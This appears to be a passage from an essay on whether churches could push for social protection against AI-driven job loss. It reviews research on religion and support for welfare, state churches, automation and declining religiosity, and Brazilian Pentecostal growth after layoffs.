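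| Vote for Austrian People's Party | 49.8% (1945) | 26.3% (2024) |
| Vote for Belgian Christian democrats | 47.7% (1950) | about 15%, for two successor parties (2024) |
| Vote for main Dutch religious parties | 53.4%, for three parties (1948) | 11.8%, after they merged (2025) |
| Vote for Italian Christian Democrats | 48.5% (1948) | none; the party dissolved in 1994 |

Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle* cites Gallup polls for the American membership figures. The American decline has slowed recently. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who call themselves Christian stayed between 60 and 64 per cent from 2019 to 2024.

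Attendance probably matters more than belief for organising workers. Methodist chapels taught people to run meetings and collect subscriptions, and Catholic workers' associations recruited in parishes. Someone who believes in God but never goes to church is much harder to recruit this way. But the churches have kept more of their institutions than their congregations, so they still have influence as employers.

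European unions can do more than their membership suggests because their agreements also cover many people who never joined. About half of employees in Germany work under a collective agreement, compared with roughly one in nine in the United States.

Most of continental Europe still uses proportional representation, which lets middle-class parties share power with parties of the poor. But the alliance of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that built the continental welfare states has lost much of its support. In Germany the two together won 82 per cent of the vote in 1957 and 45 per cent in 2025. In Austria they had to bring in a third party to form a government in 2025. Nationalist parties now compete for many of the working-class voters whom Christian Democrats once attracted through parishes and unions.

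New religious parties are unlikely to replace the old ones, because arguments about AI do not set the churches against the state, unlike the school conflicts that Manow and van Kersbergen describe. The churches have also lost their advantage as the alternative to socialism, which once gave governments and employers a reason to make concessions to Christian unions.

### Do religious voters want a larger welfare state?

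A smaller church could still be influential if its members reliably voted for social protection, but many surveys have found that religious people tend to support it less than others do. *Religion and Preferences for Social Insurance* (Scheve and Stasavage 2006) argues that religion and welfare spending are substitutes because both insure people against misfortune.

Scheve and Stasavage reason that losing a job causes distress as well as lost income. If faith and a congregation reduce the distress, the same loss does less harm, and a believer has less reason to pay taxes for insurance against it. Religious people should therefore want less social insurance than secular people do, and religious countries should spend less on it. Scheve and Stasavage found both patterns in their data. They add that people may get more from religion when their neighbours are religious too, so two otherwise similar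 countries could diverge, with one becoming religious with low benefits and the other secular with high benefits.

*The Political Economy of Beliefs* (Chen and Lind, 2019) reports survey data showing that, among the quarter of Americans who attend services at least once a week, about 14 per cent think the government spends too little on welfare, compared with roughly 21 per cent of those who never attend. Income makes a larger difference, with 12 per cent of the richest fifth of households and 36 per cent of the poorest fifth holding this view. The survey question asks about "welfare", which many Americans take to mean aid for the poor, so the answers may not apply to unemployment insurance that workers have paid for.

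Churches also provide material help. Chen and Lind report that religious participation makes up for about 35 per cent of a sudden loss of income in the United States. This fits Gruber and Hungerman's finding that churches cut their charity when New Deal relief arrived.

De La O and Rodden, whose argument Savage summarises, offer a rival explanation for why religious people support redistribution less. They think religion makes moral issues more important to voters and so draws poor believers into parties with richer ones. A religious warehouse worker might want better unemployment benefits but, because of abortion, vote for a party that opposes them. The difference matters for AI because churchgoers could support a jobs bill that their own party also backed if De La O and Rodden are right, whereas many would object to the spending itself if Scheve and Stasavage are right. According to Chen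 and Lind, Scheve and Stasavage tested whether the bundling of issues explained their results and concluded that it did not.

Even if religion does replace insurance, we can infer little from that about laws on hours, surveillance or algorithmic decisions. A congregation can support an unemployed member, but it cannot stop an employer from using software to set impossible schedules. Kuyper made a similar distinction in 1891, when he wanted a labour code but very little state aid.

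### When the state pays the churches

The political scientists John Huber and Piero Stanig argued in 2011 that the link between religion and welfare attitudes depends on how far a country separates church and state. If public money can go to religious groups, a larger welfare state does not have to compete with them.

Chen and Lind develop this into a theory of why opposition to welfare so often accompanies conservative views on family and morality. Close-knit religious groups can insure their members only if people do not take help and then leave, so they rely on strict rules and social pressure. Members who have this private insurance do not want to pay for public insurance as well, but this conflict does not arise if the state finances the church. Chen and Lind also suggest that wealthy people who want low taxes will favour separating church and state where there are many religious voters,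 because separation turns those voters against welfare.

In surveys across many countries, the link between attending services and opposing welfare disappears where there is a state church. Among members of the state church, those who attend more often support welfare more. This pattern holds for what people think the government should do about incomes, but not for how much inequality they find acceptable.

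Comparisons between countries could reflect other national differences, so Chen and Lind also looked at changes over time. In the United States, they found that court rulings separating church and state came before fundamentalists began to identify strongly as Republicans. Appeals courts assign judges to cases at random, which makes it less likely that local politics caused both the rulings and the shift in party identification. They calculate that ten Supreme Court decisions would be enough to explain fundamentalists' entire shift towards the Republicans since 1970. That is a very large effect for so few rulings, many of which ordinary churchgoers had probably never heard of, and disputes over race and abortion also changed party loyalties in those years.

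Sweden provided another test when it ended its state church in 2000. Religious Swedes then became more opposed to redistribution than religious Norwegians, whose church kept its government funding. The comparison is useful because the two countries are similar. But Chen and Lind had little data from before 2000 to show whether opinions were already diverging, and they measured religiosity by whether people wanted Christian values to be more prominent in society, which is partly a political opinion.

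If the theory is right, church leaders who want public spending on displaced workers should find it easier to persuade their members in Germany, where the state collects a church tax and funds church-run services, than in the United States. The theory would also help explain how American Protestantism could produce the Social Gospel in one century and strong opposition to welfare in the next.

### Belief and attendance

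Studies disagree partly because some treat belief and churchgoing as the same thing. Arikan and Ben-Nun Bloom (2019), in *I was hungry and you gave me food*, separated the two using survey data from about 66,000 people in 49 democracies. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-point scale between wanting more equal incomes and wanting larger differences to reward effort.

Devout people were more likely to place themselves on the political right, which reduced their support for equality by about 0.17 points. They also cared slightly more about others' welfare, and people who cared about others wanted more equality, but this effect was only 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Churchgoing reduced support for redistribution by about 0.04 points, because people who took part in religious life were happier and happier people wanted less redistribution.

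These are small effects on a ten-point scale, and a survey taken at one time cannot show that faith caused the opinions. *Do religious beliefs matter for economic values* found that belief and attendance matter about equally for a broader set of economic values, so neither measure is enough alone.

Arikan and Ben-Nun Bloom also found that the link between belief and concern for others was stronger in countries where the law provided less generous benefits. There, the overall effect of belief on support for equality could be neutral or even positive. Churches may therefore find their members most receptive where the welfare state is weak, which is roughly the situation in which the American Social Gospel writers worked. But American churchgoers' present views on welfare show that weak public benefits do not guarantee churchgoers' support.

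### Does automation make people less religious?

Automation may itself be shrinking the churches. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) suggest that people have long turned to God for help with practical problems such as illness or bad harvests, and may feel less need for religion if machines seem able to solve them. The researchers tested this idea in five studies.

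| | What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Industrial robots and the importance of religion in 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Religiosity fell by about 3% a decade where robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare |
| American cities | Growth in robots and changes in religiosity in 110 metropolitan areas | A fall of about 3% a decade where robots increased fastest |
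| New Zealand | Jobs and belief in God among 69,021 people, 2009–2020 | The odds of believing were 45% lower in jobs with more exposure to AI |
| An Indonesian food factory | Use of AI one week and religiosity the next, among 238 employees | Employees who used AI more were less religious a week later, allowing for how religious they had been |
| An experiment | 1,371 people who read about advances in either AI or science | People who read about AI reported less religious conviction |

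The first two studies controlled for differences in income and population, and the comparison of countries also controlled for access to phones and electricity. Something else, such as the kind of people who move to industrial regions, could still explain the link between robots and religion. Jackson and colleagues expect factory machinery to affect faith less than AI does, but they counted industrial robots in their studies of countries and cities.

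The New Zealand study is more informative because it followed the same people over time. Most of the 45 per cent difference it found reflects who takes which job. Among 5,542 people who answered at least six surveys, a person's odds of believing in God fell by only about 2 per cent when they had more exposure to AI than was usual for them. The study measured exposure by how important programming was in a job, which for most of 2009 to 2020 identified software developers, not people whose work AI was taking over.

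Only the experiment assigned exposure at random. When asked whether the text strengthened their faith or brought them closer to God, people who had read about AI scored 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who had read about science. But one of the science texts was about photosynthesis, which a religious reader might well find inspiring. Every participant read one kind of text or the other, so the result could mean that reading about AI weakened religious conviction or that reading about nature strengthened it.

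Taken at face value, a fall of 3 per cent a decade is far too small to explain the loss of American church members since 1999. *Modern social conditions are not the cause of decrease in religiosity* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on an analysis of values surveys from 1989 to 2020. Researchers had long thought that security, education and city life made people less religious, but the analysis found that increases in a country's average on these measures did not predict a fall in religiosity. This leaves room for other causes, including automation, but it also shows that a plausible explanation can fail when tested against changes within countries over time.

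### Job loss and new churches in Brazil

Losing work can also draw people into churches. Brazil opened its economy to imports in the early 1990s, and some regions lost far more jobs than others. In *Stop Suffering! Economic Downturns and Pentecostal Upsurge*, Costa, Marcantonio Junior and Rocha found that the regions in greater distress had a lasting rise in membership of Pentecostal churches, Protestant churches that emphasise healing and direct experience of the Holy Spirit. The paper's 2018 version adds that other Christian denominations lost members in the same regions.

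Some unemployed people founded churches. *Job loss and church creation in Brazil* studied mass layoffs, which individual workers could hardly have caused, and found that losing a job raised a person's chance of helping to start a church by 40 per cent. The increase was almost entirely in denominations that let nearly anyone become a pastor. The layoffs had no such effect on the Catholic Church, which requires years of training for priests.

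Costa and colleagues found that voters in distressed regions also elected more politicians with Pentecostal connections, but these politicians then concentrated on matters of religious principle, and the churches did not become a labour movement. Rettl proposes that economic trouble could also move votes to the right because members relied more on their churches for goods and services when exports fell. Pastors could decide who received this help, so members became more involved to show their commitment. They then heard more political messages from leaders who increasingly opposed the left-wing Workers' Party.

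Brazil's experience suggests that widespread job losses from AI could revive religion without increasing support for social insurance. Churches that can open quickly and help people directly would be best placed to grow, and they would not necessarily share the Catholic bishops' views on unions or taxes.

### Who is exposed to AI, and do they go to church?

Early factory workers were relatively easy to organise because they worked long hours in the same building and lived in the same few streets, often near a chapel. The people most exposed to AI include programmers, customer service staff and clerks, who are scattered across many employers and sometimes work from home.

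So far the clearest signs of harm are among the young. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen measured the employment gap among young workers in exposed jobs, but *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), their paper, did not find a general loss of work. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 46 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 24 called themselves Christian, compared with 80 per cent of the oldest adults. The churches are therefore weakest in the age group that may need help first. Graduates who have not found a job also have no workplace where a union could recruit them.

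Two other features of this group may help the churches. Clerical workers are mostly women, who in Western countries tend to be more religious than men. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that the jobs most open to automation by AI made up 9.6 per cent of women's employment in rich countries and 3.5 per cent of men's. Many exposed workers are also middle class, and if they begin to fear unemployment, they have their own reason to support better insurance. Nineteenth-century lawyers and officials had no such reason when cotton weavers lost their trade.

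Religious people are already wary of AI. *God or the machine (2026)* found that in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people tended to be more anxious about AI, and that among 411 religious Americans, the more religious were more likely to see it as a threat. Its possible explanations for the American result included the belief that God created people in his image and a dislike of "playing God". Jackson and colleagues also found religious people less favourable to automation, even after allowing for their views on science.

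This wariness does not always keep people from using the technology. Zheng (2026) found in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that religiosity may make people more likely to ask AI for moral advice, partly because they see it as an authority. If that becomes common, chatbots could take over some of the clergy's role in giving guidance, and some of their influence.

Neither anxiety nor trust translates directly into a view on employment policy. A believer who thinks AI violates human nature might want to ban some uses of it and still oppose a tax to fund retraining for clerks. Polls about AI in general therefore poorly predict how churchgoers would vote on a jobs bill.

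### Speed

The handloom weavers' pay fell over a generation, and the Ten Hours campaign lasted from 1830 to 1847. AI has spread much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Zheng cites a figure of 900 million weekly users in early 2026. That figure does not measure job losses, and firms often take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, but the software does not require a new factory or port.

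Rapid change mostly works against religious movements, which took decades to build unions, train leaders and agree on a programme. But a sudden crisis can help people who have a proposal ready, as the scare of 1918 helped Aalberse in the Netherlands. Fast job losses would therefore favour churches that had already drafted specific laws, and few have done so for AI.

### Global firms

A mill owner in 1847 could not easily move his mill to escape the Ten Hours Act. An AI developer, however, can sell its service in a country where it has few staff and little taxable profit, which makes redistribution harder for a single government. About 140 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for large multinational companies. In January 2026, participating countries agreed to exempt multinationals based in the United States from its main provisions, which would benefit the leading American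 AI companies.

Workplace rules are less vulnerable because the hospital or bank that uses the software still has local employees, and a government can regulate how it treats them. Regulators of a large market can also impose conditions on foreign developers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software that selects job applicants as high-risk, wherever its developer is based.

Global firms therefore weaken national campaigns for taxes more than those for labour protection. Because these firms operate across borders, the Catholic Church may also have an advantage over unions. Most unions are national, while the Church has bishops and members both in the countries where companies develop AI and in those where people label its data. But an international organisation still has to persuade each government separately.

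### Labour's bargaining power

German steelworkers and Pacific dockworkers won concessions after the war because their employers could not operate without them. If AI could do most of a firm's work, the firm's employees would lose that bargaining power, no matter how many of them belonged to a union.

Industrial robots may already have had a milder effect of this kind. *Unions and robots* studied American congressional districts from 2004 to 2014, using differences in international competition to separate the effect of robots from other local changes. One more robot per thousand workers made members of Congress two percentage points less likely to vote with the unions. The proposed reason is that robots make skilled workers more productive, so they give up more by spending time on union activity, and fewer of them join. AI could have the same effect on workers it makes more productive, and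 a harsher one on workers it replaces.

If workers lost bargaining power, the churches would have more to do, since they have usually been most active where workers were weakest. But they would also lose their most useful ally, the unions.

Workers who lost their jobs to AI could not usefully strike, but they would still have the vote, which most of the weavers lacked. Pensioners cannot usefully strike either, yet governments are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. However, pensioners know which benefit they want to defend, while workers displaced by AI would first have to agree on what to ask for.
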